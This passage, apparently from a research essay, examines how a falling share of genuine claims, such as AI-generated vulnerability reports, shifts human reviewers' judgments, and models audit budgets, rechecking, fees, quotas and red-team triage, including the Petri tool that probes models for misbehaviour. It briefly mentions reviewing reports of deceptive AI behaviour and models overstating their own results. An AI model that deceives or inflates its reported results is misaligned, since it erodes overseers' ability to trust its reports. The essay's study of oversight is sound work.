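The team without feedback misses fewer than half as many genuine findings as the team with feedback, but it accepts more than four times as many false claims. Which team does worse depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Real teams would probably shift less, since people in Lyu's experiments did not fully return to their earlier rate of "yes" answers.

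Most teams that review vulnerability reports fall between these cases. Since nearly all the mistakes they hear about are false acceptances, they may become stricter than they would with complete feedback. Nobody seems to have tested this in reviewers of AI claims, and Lyu and colleagues noted in 2021 that the effects of delayed and incomplete feedback were unknown.

Rarity seems more likely to make reviewers accept more when they review reports that an AI system has misbehaved. Categories such as "deceptive" have unclear boundaries, and reviewers may never find out why the system acted as it did. If serious misbehaviour became rarer, they might start to count milder cases as failures, and confirmed failures would then fall more slowly than serious ones. Levari and colleagues make a similar point about institutions that fail to notice their own success because they judge each new case against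 a background that has improved.

A strict criterion can also persist after the base rate recovers. In the blood-cell study, some novices first did a block with feedback, in which blast cells were rare by the end, and then a block without feedback. Half of the first 120 cells in the second block were blasts, but the novices' criterion averaged 0.89 over those cells and did not relax along the way. Novices who started without feedback had an average criterion of 0.04 at the same prevalence. Reviewers who became strict while curl's queue was at its worst in 2025 might likewise have remained too strict in 2026, especially if they seldom learned about genuine reports they had rejected.

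The share of claims a team accepts doesn't show which way its criterion has moved. In the example, a team that kept the same criterion would accept 9% of claims after the base rate fell, down from 15%. A team that became somewhat more lenient might accept 12%, and would still seem stricter than before.

A better test would give reviewers comparable sets of borderline claims before and after the base rate falls, mixed into the normal queue. One group would learn the outcome of each decision and the other would not. If the first group accepted fewer of the borderline claims after the fall and the second accepted more, that would support the feedback account. If both accepted fewer, knowing or sensing that genuine findings were rare would seem to be enough to make reviewers stricter. Recording how long reviewers spent on each rejected claim would also help show whether they had considered the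 evidence and found it too weak, or had stopped looking sooner.

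## Does the effect hold for written claims?

A reviewer reading a vulnerability report can see the claim, often in the first sentence, and has to decide whether to believe it rather than search for a hidden shape. Base rates could still influence that decision. *More than true or false*, a paper on how people read scientific claims, cites the suggestion that people intuitively judge truth partly by how often information is true in general, along with how easily a statement reads and whether it fits what they remember.

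The evidence on statements is mixed. In some experiments, people who saw mostly false news headlines became more likely to reject true ones. In lie-detection experiments, people kept believing most of what they heard, no matter how much of it was false.

### Mostly true and mostly false news feeds

*Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation*, by Orchinik and colleagues, reports the clearest case of people adapting. In a large survey experiment, people were randomly given a news feed of mostly true or mostly false headlines. They made more errors, and faster ones, on whichever type was rarer in their feed, and fewer errors on the common type. The prevalence effect therefore appeared with written claims, as people with mostly false feeds were more likely to dismiss a true headline.

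The speed of the errors suggests that people were already leaning towards "false". In the diffusion decision model, someone with that leaning needs little evidence to answer "false", so mistaken "false" answers tend to come quickly. General carelessness would have produced more errors on both types of headline.

Orchinik and colleagues modelled how people reached their decisions and concluded that people's intuitions worked like Bayesian priors, or estimates of how likely a headline is to be true before they consider its content. Suppose a quarter of the headlines in a feed are true. A reader with a d' of 2 who uses the most accurate criterion would reject 33% of true headlines and believe 6% of false ones. If three-quarters are true, an equally skilled reader would reject 6% of true headlines and believe 33% of false ones.

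The learned prior becomes a problem when the feed changes. *Adaptive Intuitions in Complex Media Environments Shape Belief in Misinformation* (Orchinik, 2024), a thesis on the first experiment, reports that people's intuitions carried over to new environments. If the reader of the mostly false feed moved to an evenly mixed one and kept the same prior, they would still reject 33% of true headlines, about twice the 16% that would be best there. Novices in the blood-cell study likewise stayed strict after the base rate had recovered. The later paper reports only "some" persistence, so 33% is probably too high.

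Orchinik and colleagues found the same pattern of errors in a replication that offered incentives, which makes it less likely that the errors came from a lack of effort.

People also seem to notice how accurate a feed is when nobody has asked them to check it. Orchinik, Rand and Bhui (2024), in *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, studied the tendency to believe a statement more after seeing it repeatedly. They showed 4,966 people a feed of 16 headlines, of which either 12 or four were true, and asked whether they would like, comment on or share them. Participants then rated their belief in 18 headlines, some of which they had already seen. Repetition increased belief much less among people who saw the mostly false feed, although the effects were only a few points on a 100-point scale.

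Several people may report the same flaw to a vulnerability queue. Their reports corroborate one another if the people are usually reliable and worked independently. If they all asked the same AI model, the reports might all repeat the same mistake.

### Does a bad feed always make people sceptical?

*Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust* (Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian, 2024) provides the main evidence against a general shift. In two online experiments, 2,735 Americans saw sets of headlines of which 17%, 33%, 50%, 66% or 83% were false. People who saw more false headlines trusted the news less and became more overconfident in their ability to spot falsehoods. But they did not rate the headlines as less accurate, and they were no better or worse at distinguishing true headlines from false ones.

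An earlier preprint of the same study (Altay and colleagues, 2023) reported instead that a higher share of false headlines made people more likely to rate true news as false. Its title ended with "Fuels Skepticism in News Judgment", which the published version changed to "Fuels Overconfidence". Both versions describe two experiments with 2,735 participants, so the result may depend on how the researchers analysed the data, and any increase in scepticism was probably small.

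The experiments were also short. The preprint reports 49,158 judgments, about 18 per person. A curl maintainer may read that many reports in under three weeks and keep reviewing new ones for years.

Lee and colleagues did find a shift in *From Truth-Oriented to False-Oriented Judgments* (2026). They showed 499 people true and false health and science information, either in runs of one kind or in a balanced mix. After a run of false items, people were more likely to call later information false. Their judgments also became more accurate, possibly because they had been too trusting to begin with. Growing more suspicious therefore isn't always harmful, but a reviewer who already rejects most reports has less to gain from it.

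The headline studies make it likely that a low share of true claims can make readers stricter, but they don't establish that the effect is usually large. Their participants judged short statements, whereas a security engineer may have hours to investigate a report.

### Rare phishing emails

Phishing emails try to trick people into giving away passwords or other private information. These emails are the rare items in these studies, so the studies test whether people overlook rare falsehoods rather than rare truths.

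In Sawyer and Hancock's *Hacking The Human* (2018), people did a simulated clerical job that involved 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%, and accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of prevalence, as it did for rare items in the Airport Scanner game. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox", because software that blocks most attacks may leave people less able to spot the rest.

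The study had only 33 participants, all students, according to the security company Kaspersky. At the lowest rate, a person received three attacks, so falling for one more would raise their miss rate by 33 percentage points.

*Within-Email Visual Emphasis and Phishing Detection Accuracy* describes a study in which Sarno and Neider (2021) had 54 people sort 100 emails, of which 5, 25 or 50 were phishing attempts. Sarno and Neider also found an effect, concluding that people became less sensitive to attacks when attacks were rare.

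But Wei's (2023) master's thesis, *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, did not replicate the effect with real emails and a larger set of messages. Prevalence was 1%, 3%, 5% or 20%, and the groups did not differ significantly in misses, response criterion or sensitivity (d'). At such low prevalences, the null result could easily reflect how few phishing emails each person saw. Still, the positive findings also come from small studies, so the phishing research only weakly supports a prevalence effect in reading.

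### People who keep believing

Research on lie detection suggests the opposite. Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, argues that people presume others are honest unless something makes them suspicious. He calls this truth-default theory in *Deception and Deception Detection* and considers the presumption useful because most communication is honest. In his experiments, people always judged more than half of the messages to be honest, so they were more accurate on truths than on lies.

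Levine and Hee Sun Park used this difference to predict how overall accuracy changes with the base rate:

accuracy = (accuracy on truths × share of truths) + (accuracy on lies × share of lies).

The equation is true by definition if the two accuracy figures were measured at the base rate in question. The model makes a testable prediction because it assumes those figures stay the same when the base rate changes. If they do, overall accuracy rises in a straight line as the share of truths increases.

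Levine and colleagues tested this in 2006 with eight base rates. Their judges correctly identified 67% of truths and 34% of lies, and overall accuracy rose linearly with the share of truths, as predicted. With those figures, each ten-point increase in that share adds 3.3 points to accuracy.

The table shows what this would mean in a vulnerability queue if genuine claims are treated as truths and false claims as lies. It compares a reviewer who performs like Levine's judges with a hypothetical doubter whose accuracy figures for truths and lies are swapped.

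| Share of genuine claims | Accuracy of the believer | Accuracy of the doubter |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 65% | 36% |
| 50% | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| 15% | 39% | 62% |
| 5% | 36% | 65% |

At a base rate of 5%, the believer would accept about 660 of 1,000 claims. Only 33 or 34 of those would be genuine, or about 5%, which is hardly better than the original queue. The doubter would be right much more often, but only about 5% of the claims they accepted would be genuine too. Neither has any real ability to tell genuine claims from false ones. The believer accepts 67% of genuine claims and 66% of false ones, which gives a d' of about 0.03.

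A competent maintainer should do far better than this. Levine's judges had to decide whether a person was lying, and he argues that how honest people seem has little to do with whether they are honest. He notes that outside the laboratory, people discover most lies later, through a confession or other evidence. A maintainer can look for such evidence by running the code. The believer in the table is more like a reviewer who accepts a report because it sounds professional.

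### What an evenly split test hides

Someone who believes every claim and someone who doubts every claim get the same score when half of the claims are genuine. This is a problem for lie detection research, nearly all of which uses that split. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) revisits the field's best-known meta-analysis, by Bond and DePaulo, with this split in mind. Levine puts average accuracy across such studies at just under 54%, but that average could come from people who believe almost everything, people who believe almost nothing, or people with no leaning either way. The accuracy of these groups would differ greatly if only 5% of claims were genuine.

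A project that tested its reviewers on an even mix of genuine and false reports could make the same mistake. It would need to record accuracy on each kind separately, and even then it would have to assume that both figures hold in the real queue. Research on lie detection gives that assumption some support, but the headline experiments of Orchinik and colleagues are evidence against it.

### Why don't judges of lies adapt?

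A straight line on the Park–Levine graph is evidence that people aren't adapting to how common lies are. If judges became more suspicious as lies became more common, they would catch a larger share of them when most statements were lies. Accuracy would then be lowest near an even split and rise towards both ends. Orchinik's participants should show this pattern, because they did better on whichever type of headline was common.

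*The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014) found that in live conversation, too, accuracy rose linearly with the share of honest messages. Across three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 people, the average correlation between the two was 0.61. The linear effect appeared whether judges took part in the conversation or only watched, whether or not they already knew the other person, and whether they had previously been exposed to truths or to lies. The last result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people quickly learn to expect more of what they have just seen.

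One plausible explanation is that people can't adapt to lies they don't recognise. With the accuracy figures from 2006, a judge would call 67% of messages honest if 95% were truths and 66% if 95% were lies, so people would seem about equally honest in both cases. A reader with a d' of 2 and no initial leaning would instead believe 81% of a feed that was 95% true and 19% of one that was 5% true, and would almost certainly notice the difference. Many false headlines are recognisably false, so readers can learn something about the base rate even if nobody tells them.

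This explanation implies that reviewers of AI claims may become too strict and reject genuine findings when the queue is obviously bad, for example when reports describe functions that don't exist. If AI systems get better at making false claims look genuine, reviewers will have less warning that the queue is bad, and those who don't adapt will accept more false claims. The same project could therefore go from too strict to too lenient without any change in its base rate. This is an inference, and it applies best to teams that rarely learn whether their decisions were right.

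Reviewers who can't recognise false claims can still learn from outside feedback that they accepted them, however convincing the claims looked. But recognising false items doesn't guarantee that people will become more inclined to disbelieve. People who judged coloured dots without feedback became more willing to say "blue" when blue was rare, even though they could tell the colours apart. People may judge headlines differently because they compare them with what they know about the world, not just with the previous few items. The headline experiments mainly varied the mix of items, so they can't show how much feedback contributes.

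Warnings give people a reason to be suspicious before they read anything. In lie detection, suspicion makes people better at identifying lies but worse at identifying truths, and these effects roughly cancel out when half the statements are lies. If only 5% of claims were genuine, suspicion would raise overall accuracy, but reviewers would also miss more genuine findings. *Study shows how efforts to combat misinformation might undermine trust* (Lubag, 2024) describes research suggesting that warnings and fact-checks can make accurate news seem less credible.

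Putting warnings on some false headlines can make readers believe the unlabelled ones more, because they may assume that someone has checked those. A project that tags obvious AI slop should probably make clear whether an untagged report has passed a check or is still waiting for one.

Suspicion can also lead people to check claims rather than reject them. In *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims*, Orticio, Meyer and Kidd exposed children aged four to seven to statements that were all true or included false ones. In two experiments with 122 children, those who had heard falsehoods gathered more evidence before deciding whether a new claim was true, and they checked more when a larger share of the earlier statements had been false. The opposite happens in visual search, where people look for less time when targets are rare. But checking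 presumably took the children little effort, and a maintainer who needs an hour to check each report may check less when many of the reports in the queue are false.

### Nobody seems to have tested AI claims directly

No published experiment appears to have varied how many of the AI claims shown to expert human reviewers were genuine and measured what the reviewers accepted. Several studies include some parts of this design.

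*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) asked people to check answers that an AI system had extracted from science news articles. The researchers made an average of 30% of the answers wrong and recorded how often people accepted answers, how accurately they judged them and how long they took. Participants saw either the original article alone, the three most relevant passages, or an AI-written explanation of the answer. The researchers varied this supporting information but kept the share of wrong answers the same, so the study did not test the effect of prevalence, though its design could easily be adapted to do so.

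In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists rated the points that human and AI reviewers had made about papers in Nature-family journals. They considered 92.3% of the best human reviewers' points correct, and the AI systems scored 6 to 10 percentage points lower. The scientists therefore judged most of the AI claims correct, unlike the reports in a vulnerability queue with few genuine findings. The study used the scientists' ratings as the standard of correctness, so it couldn't measure how often they rejected a genuine point.

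Slocum, Wu and colleagues tested whether security experts whose job is to find weaknesses by attacking systems would ignore the base rate. They placed features on a server that looked like a vulnerability but were extremely unlikely to be one in that context. The task involved an improbable clue on one server, not a long series of reports in which reviewers might gradually change their criterion.

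The content of an AI claim could also affect how people respond to unreliable AI. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people saw an AI system's verdicts on whether statements were truthful and then gave their own ratings. With a low-accuracy system, people's ratings were on average about 22 points more trusting than the AI's when it called a statement deceptive, and about 8 points less trusting when it called one truthful. People generally departed further from the AI's verdict when it expressed more confidence. People reviewing an AI monitor's reports of deception might therefore resist them partly because they are accusations, apart from any effect of the monitor's error rate.

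## How should an audit budget change when fewer claims are genuine?

When fewer claims are genuine, each confirmed finding takes more hours of review. That can justify a bigger budget or a smaller one, depending on how much a finding is worth and what else the reviewers could do with the time. Some of the budget also has to go to rechecking rejected claims, because otherwise reviewers learn very little about the genuine findings they rejected.

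### The cost of a confirmed finding

If a review costs c, a share p of the claims are genuine, and reviewers accept a share s of the genuine ones, then on average

cost per confirmed finding = c / (p × s).

Suppose a team has 40 hours a week, enough for 80 half-hour reviews, and confirms 80% of the genuine findings it reviews. At a base rate of 15%, it confirms 9.6 findings a week and spends about 4.2 hours of review per confirmed finding. At a base rate of 5%, it confirms 3.2 a week and spends 12.5 hours on each. To confirm 9.6 a week at the lower rate, the team would need 240 reviews, or 120 hours a week.

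The formula ignores false acceptances. With a specificity of 95%, the team accepts three or four false claims a week whether the base rate is 15% or 5%, but at 5% it gets only a third as many genuine findings. If each false acceptance wastes another five hours before someone notices the mistake, the time per genuine finding rises to about 5.9 hours at a base rate of 15% and 18.4 hours at 5%.

Eighteen hours would be a bargain for a severe flaw but a poor use of time for a trivial one.

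### How long should each review take?

Half an hour per claim may also be the wrong amount of time. *Counting the Bandages* models this choice for someone checking an AI's draft for errors. The model builds on the mathematician Bernard Koopman's work on how to divide limited search effort among the places where a target might be. The version below adapts it to a search for genuine findings, so the numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

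Suppose a reviewer needs κ minutes on average to confirm a genuine claim, and is equally likely to succeed in each minute of work, however long they have already spent. After V minutes, the chance that they have confirmed it is 1 − e^(−V/κ). They never confirm a false claim. If a confirmed finding is worth B minutes of reviewer time, the expected gain from reviewing a claim for V minutes is

pB(1 − e^(−V/κ)) − V.

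Another minute is worth spending as long as it adds more than a minute's worth of expected findings. The best review time is therefore

V = κ × ln(pB/κ),

or zero if p is below κ/B. The share of genuine findings that the reviewer misses at this best time is κ/(pB).

| Base rate | Average time to confirm (κ) | Value of a finding (B) | Best review time | Genuine findings missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
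| 15% | 20 minutes | 10 hours | 30 minutes | 22% |
| 5% | 20 minutes | 10 hours | 8 minutes | 67% |
| 3% | 20 minutes | 10 hours | none | 100% |
| 5% | 20 minutes | 100 hours | 54 minutes | 7% |
| 5% | 5 minutes | 10 hours | 9 minutes | 17% |

With the values in the top three rows, reviewing stops being worthwhile below a base rate of 3.3%. At 5%, the net gain is about two minutes per claim, compared with 40 minutes at 15%.

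People also give up sooner when they search images for rare targets. Based on the model, some of this seems sensible, but we can't tell from it whether they give up at the right point.

In the last row, reporters must supply a test that lets reviewers confirm a genuine flaw in five minutes instead of 20. The best review time hardly changes, but misses fall from 67% to 17%.

The model also assumes that reviewers could do something equally useful with any time they save. Suppose instead that they have a fixed number of hours that can only go to this queue, and more claims than they can read. If opening and understanding each claim takes five minutes, the number of findings per minute is

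p(1 − e^(−V/κ)) / (V + 5).

The base rate multiplies the whole expression, so it doesn't change the best V. With κ at 20, the reviewer should spend about 13 minutes on each claim after the first five, whether 15% or 5% are genuine. A lower base rate therefore justifies shorter reviews only if the reviewers have something better to do, such as fixing the flaws they have already confirmed.

The logarithmic rule also depends on a constant chance of success. *Counting the Bandages* tries other patterns and finds that the rule no longer holds. Real reviewers can disprove some claims quickly and don't need the rest of the time set aside for them.

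### The danger of stopping

A team that underestimates the base rate loses more than one that overestimates it by the same factor. With κ at 20 minutes and B at 10 hours, a team that believes the base rate is 5% when it is 15% reviews each claim for 8 minutes instead of 30, and loses about 18 minutes of value per claim. A team that believes the base rate is 45% reviews each claim for too long, but loses less than 9 minutes of value per claim.

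Believing that the base rate is 3% would be worse still, because the team would stop reviewing and couldn't tell if the claims had improved. Curl's share of genuine reports recovered within months, so a team in this position should keep reviewing a small random sample even when the model predicts that reviewing isn't worthwhile.

Stopping audits could also make the claims worse. In *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, Cao (2026) argues that evaluators stop checking when the cost exceeds the stakes multiplied by their ability to tell good work from bad. Good and bad work then earn the same reward, so people who spend years learning to do good work can no longer cover their costs and leave. This lowers the average quality further and makes checking even less worthwhile. Cao's counterexample is legal practice, where lawyers still check AI-written briefs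 because courts raise the stakes by punishing them for invented citations.

### Rechecking rejected claims

At a base rate of 5%, the reviewer described earlier, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, rejects about 912 of every 1,000 claims. Ten of those rejected claims are genuine, or one in 91. At a base rate of 1%, only one rejected claim in 471 is genuine. The rejections look more accurate at the lower base rate, even though the reviewer misses 20% of genuine findings in both cases.

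The main reason to recheck rejected claims is to estimate the miss rate, because rechecking is a slow way to find more vulnerabilities. At a 5% base rate, with half-hour checks, a second reviewer with the same sensitivity as the first would need about 57 hours to recover one genuine finding from the rejected pile, compared with 12.5 hours to find one among new claims. The 57-hour estimate is probably too low, because claims that one reviewer wrongly rejected are likely to be hard for the next reviewer too.

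A team can recheck a small sample of rejected claims, find nothing genuine, and still have missed a large share of the genuine findings. By the rule of three, if a random sample of n cases contains no examples of something, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n. So if a team rechecks 100 randomly chosen rejected claims and finds that all are false, up to about 3% of all the rejected claims could still be genuine. With 912 rejected claims, that is up to 27 missed findings. If the team had correctly accepted 40, it could be missing as many as 40% of the genuine findings.

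A reviewer who misses 20% of genuine claims would also produce a clean sample of 100 about a third of the time at a base rate of 5%, and about 80% of the time at 1%. To show that fewer than one in 91 rejected claims is genuine, the team would need about 270 clean rechecks. For one in 471, the rule gives about 1,400, which is more than the number of rejected claims in a queue of 1,000. A team with a very low base rate would have to pool several months of rejections or estimate its misses another way, for example with planted cases.

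These calculations assume that the people rechecking claims are always right. If they recognise only 80% of genuine findings, the team needs a 25% larger sample for the same assurance.

### Checking part of a long document

Some claims are long documents, such as research reports or proofs, in which a single false statement can invalidate the whole document. A reviewer with limited time might check a few statements and accept the document if they hold up. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate how strongly passing this check supports the whole document.

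In their main example, half of all documents are reliable and the other half contain two false statements each. The reviewer checks five statements at random and passes the document if all five are true. If documents have ten statements, 22% of the unreliable ones pass, and a document that passes has an 82% chance of being reliable. If documents have 80 statements, 88% of the unreliable ones pass, and a document that passes has only a 53% chance of being reliable, up from 50% before the check. To raise that chance to 80%, the reviewer would have to check 40 statements.

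Padding a document with true statements therefore makes it more likely to pass and makes a pass less informative. The problem is much smaller if the number of errors grows in proportion to the document's length. When a fifth of the statements in every unreliable document were false, the chance that a passing document was reliable fell only from 82% to 76% as length increased from 10 to 80 statements.

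Bańka and Chudziak also tested the model on documents assembled from two collections of labelled factual statements, and the results closely matched its predictions. This is weak evidence about real reviews, because the test replaced the reviewer with the labels, which were always right. The researchers point out that real documents may also have errors that cluster and statements that matter more than others.

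Their example starts with a base rate of 50%, and the results are much worse when good documents are rare. If only 5% are reliable, passing the five-statement check raises the chance that a document is reliable to 19% if it has ten statements and to 5.7% if it has 80. To be 80% confident in the longer document, a reviewer would have to check 71 of its 80 statements. When most documents are bad, a short check can rule some out but gives little reason to accept the rest.

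### How overload can make the queue worse

People decide whether to submit claims partly by how the review process treats them, so claims don't arrive at a fixed rate, as we have assumed so far. Economists and biologists have modelled this for academic journals, which face a similar surge in submissions. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites figures from the publisher Elsevier showing that submissions rose from 3.5 million in 2024 to more than 4.2 million in 2025.

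The simplest effect is delay. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) models reviewers as a single queue in which the average time to a decision is 1/(μ − M) weeks, where μ is the number of papers they can review per week and M is the number that arrive. If reviewers can handle ten a week and eight arrive, a decision takes half a week on average. If 9.9 arrive, an increase of less than a quarter, it takes ten weeks, which is 20 times as long.

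In this model, the wait deters some researchers with genuine work from submitting, starting with those who gain least from publishing in the journal. The remaining genuine papers are better on average, so the journal may seem to be improving while it loses good work. A vulnerability team that judged its process by the average quality of the reports it accepts could also mistake a loss of good reports for an improvement.

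Overload can also make reviews less accurate. *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2026) presents a model in which authors submit a paper if its chance of acceptance is greater than the cost of submitting divided by the reward. If the reward is five times the cost, any chance above 20% is enough. When submissions rise, editors have to ask more of their best reviewers or turn to worse ones. Reviews become less accurate, which gives weak papers a better chance, so more authors submit and the load rises again.

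Bergstrom and Gross focus mainly on the growing rewards of publishing in top journals, but their model depends only on the ratio of reward to cost, so cheaper production has the same effect as larger rewards. The scan that Contrast Security described cost about nine cents per finding. If a bounty paid $500 and submitting a finding took no further effort, any finding with a better than one in 5,600 chance of acceptance would be worth submitting.

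Bergstrom and Gross assume that accuracy falls as the load rises but do not measure how quickly. *AI and Publication Commons*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, models a similar process in which AI assistance causes the extra submissions.

Reviewers may also offer less time. In Achim's model, they volunteer more when they expect their reviews to establish more scientific knowledge. When papers become easier to produce, weaker researchers can more easily imitate the ambitious projects of stronger ones. Beyond some point, both the time reviewers offer and the knowledge they verify stop growing and may fall, even if the editor assigns reviews optimally. If editors could see each paper's quality directly, easier production would reduce neither, so the harm comes from the difficulty of telling good papers from bad ones and not from the number of papers alone.

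The evidence that reviewers are withdrawing is mixed. Achim cites data from a large submission system in which reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. But invitations more than doubled over the eight years the data cover, so the total number of reviews may not have fallen.

### Can a review system collapse?

In Bergstrom and Gross's account, the system eventually returns to normal after a temporary surge in submissions, though the feedback slows the recovery. Bichler and Gopal describe a more serious outcome, in which the journal permanently loses its genuine authors.

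Bichler and Gopal's model adds the journal's credibility, which they define as the share of accepted papers that are genuine (the same as precision). Authors value acceptance less when credibility is low, so some with genuine papers submit elsewhere, which lowers credibility further. In the paper's numerical example, the journal would receive at most one unit of genuine work and can review 1.5 units in total.

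| Junk submissions | Genuine submissions | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.97 | 91% |
| 0.40 | 0.73 | 65% |
| 0.68 | 0.29 | 30% |
| slightly more | 0 | 0% |

Genuine submissions fall gradually, then suddenly drop to zero. Reducing the junk afterwards doesn't bring them back, because no author wants to be the first to return to a journal whose acceptances mean nothing. With junk at 0.40, the journal would recover only if genuine submissions rose above about 0.07.

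The example assumes that reviewers accept junk as readily as genuine papers, so they can't tell the two apart at all. If they never accepted junk, it would cause delays but not this trap. The reviewer with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% accepts false claims one-sixteenth as often as genuine ones, so the same amount of junk would do far less harm to their credibility than in the example.

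Bichler and Gopal chose their numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from data. The recovery at curl is a reason to doubt that vulnerability queues behave this way, although curl had stopped paying for reports by then. Many people who report vulnerabilities also want the flaw fixed, and that motive doesn't depend on what else the project has accepted. The model probably fits better where the main reward is the reviewer's approval.

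### Fees and deposits

Submission fees make it less attractive to submit work that is unlikely to be accepted. Fourie (2026), in *The Price of Submission*, found that 113 of 500 leading economics journals charge a fee, typically about $143. The share is 68% among the top 50 journals and 2% among the bottom 50.

A fee at one journal may send papers to another. Fourie calculates that if half of rejected authors try again each time, up to five journals in total, each paper generates 1.94 submissions on average. If all of them try again, the average is five. A fee reduces reviewers' total work only if authors give up sooner or move to journals that use fewer reviews per paper.

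Vulnerability reports differ from journal papers because only curl's developers can accept a report of a flaw in curl. But a finder put off by a fee could publish the flaw before it is fixed, or sell it to an attacker. A project that charges for reports therefore risks more than a journal does when it turns away a good paper.

A refundable deposit might seem fairer than a fee. Suppose a project pays $500 for a genuine vulnerability, and writing a report takes almost no time or money. If the project charges a $50 fee, submitting is worthwhile when the chance of acceptance is above 10%. If it instead takes a $50 deposit and returns it when it accepts the report, the threshold is almost the same, about 9%. But someone whose report has an 80% chance of acceptance always loses $50 with the fee, and loses only $10 on average with the deposit.

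That advantage depends on reviewers accepting most genuine findings. At a base rate of 5%, a reviewer with a d' of 2 who aims only for accuracy rejects 68% of genuine findings, so people who submit them would lose $34 on average. If a project introduced deposits because its base rate had fallen, its reviewers might also have become stricter, and the deposits would then penalize many of the people it wanted to hear from. The project would also have to decide whether to return deposits for real bugs that aren't vulnerabilities, since people might stop reporting such bugs if it kept the money.

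Deposits also exclude people who can't pay upfront, and Fourie points out that refunding the fee later doesn't help them. Charging them afterwards would help, but only if the project could make them pay, which would be difficult with anonymous accounts. Bergstrom and Gross warn that fees tend to select authors whose institutions can pay. In security, a fee that deterred an independent researcher might not deter a company that scans thousands of projects. Some journals waive fees for authors in low-income countries, and a software project could do the same for people who have reported genuine flaws before, though that wouldn't help newcomers.

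### Quotas

Limits on the number of submissions don't depend on money. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) lists several limits that began in 2026. For example, the preprint site arXiv limited people to two submissions a month from October 1, after monthly submissions nearly doubled in two years.

A quota forces authors to choose their best work, so it helps only if they know which of their papers are best. They seem to be fairly good at this, even if they overestimate their chances of acceptance. In a survey Lawford cites, authors at a computer science conference typically gave their papers a 70% chance of acceptance when only about 25% got in. But at another conference, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than the reviewers' scores did. Overconfidence does no harm under a quota because the quota uses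 only the ranking.

Lawford compares quotas with fees that would produce the same amount of reviewing. If everyone responds to fees the same way, fees work better, because an author with several excellent papers can submit them all. If some authors are much more sensitive to fees than others, quotas can work better. As AI lets each author produce more papers, the fee must rise to keep the reviewers' load constant, and it can eventually exclude some authors. Suppose reviewers have time for two papers per author, and half the authors are twice as sensitive to fees as the rest. By Lawford's formula, the more sensitive half stop submitting once everyone has eight papers to choose from.

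Quotas don't limit the number of people who submit, and co-authors can take turns submitting. In a vulnerability queue, someone could presumably open more accounts. A strict quota would also hold back a careful team with 20 genuine findings as much as a careless one with 20 false ones. The journal *California Management Review* already had submission limits when it introduced fees in September 2026, and said the limits had not been enough.

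### Alternatives to restricting submissions

Journals could instead reduce reviewers' workload without deciding who may submit. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) proposes a voluntary lottery that removes some papers at random before review. If a lighter workload makes reviewers accurate enough, their better decisions about the remaining papers more than make up for the good papers lost. A lottery would be hard to justify for vulnerability reports, since it is as likely to discard a severe flaw as a minor one.

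*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) proposes reviewing in stages. Other authors first sort short summaries, about ten an hour, and only some papers go on to full review. In the paper's simulations, an early stage as reliable as one full review wrongly removes 0.3% of the very best papers. The proposal works less well for excellent papers if the early stage is much noisier than a full review, and nobody has measured how much less reliable judgments of summaries are than judgments of full papers. AI-written summaries could widen this gap, since the models Epoch AI tested overstated their own results.

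## How should a red team sort machine-made findings?

Red-teaming means deliberately testing a system for failures, ideally before an attacker finds them. AI now does much of the searching. Scanners look for flaws in software, and automated testers try to provoke other AI models into misbehaving. One example is Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic. A researcher describes a behaviour to investigate, and Petri holds simulated conversations with the model being tested. AI judges then score the conversations and pass the most concerning ones to people. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

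AI tools can produce far more findings than a red team can read. The team should probably run tests that take little effort first, then have experts read the remaining findings, starting with those that would do the most harm if missed. The team should estimate that harm itself, because reporters and AI scanners often exaggerate it.

### Queues built never to miss

In *Needle problem?*, Casey Ellis (2026) describes how Bugcrowd, a bug bounty platform he helped build, designed its queues so that reviewers would never reject a real vulnerability. Reviewing a false report wastes an hour, whereas rejecting a real one leaves the flaw open and may drive away the researcher who found it. Ellis still thinks the principle is right, but in practice it requires a skilled person to spend an hour on every plausible report, which is sustainable only if plausible false reports are rare.

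He also passes on figures from a talk about Microsoft's queue. Submissions rose tenfold to around 10,000 a month, and an engineer needs at least an hour to confirm that a reported problem doesn't exist. The share of reports with "nothing to fix" peaked at 42% and has since fallen to 24%. Even at 24%, disproving those reports would take at least 2,400 hours a month, or about 15 engineers working full time.

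Stenberg's October slides give $128,000 as the cost of reviewing the 3,560 findings from the $315 scan. The figure is a vendor's estimate from Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners*. Contrast multiplied the number of findings by half an hour of an engineer's time at $72 an hour. The company promotes a rival approach, which monitors software while it runs, so it has a reason to make scanning look expensive. It also used a deliberately simple scan for this example. Still, if a review costs $36, almost any automatic test that removes false findings will pay for itself, provided it doesn't remove many genuine ones.

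### The triage line

A triage line puts claims through a series of steps, with the most expensive last:

1. **Completeness check.** A vulnerability report should name the software version and the faulty code, and explain how to trigger the flaw. A report of an AI failure should include the whole conversation and the model's settings.
2. **Duplicate removal.** The team groups reports of the same flaw and keeps one.
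3. **Automatic reproduction.** A program runs the demonstration, or repeats the conversation with the model.
4. **Severity ranking.** The team orders the remaining claims by the harm they could do.
5. **Expert review.** A specialist decides whether each claim is genuine.

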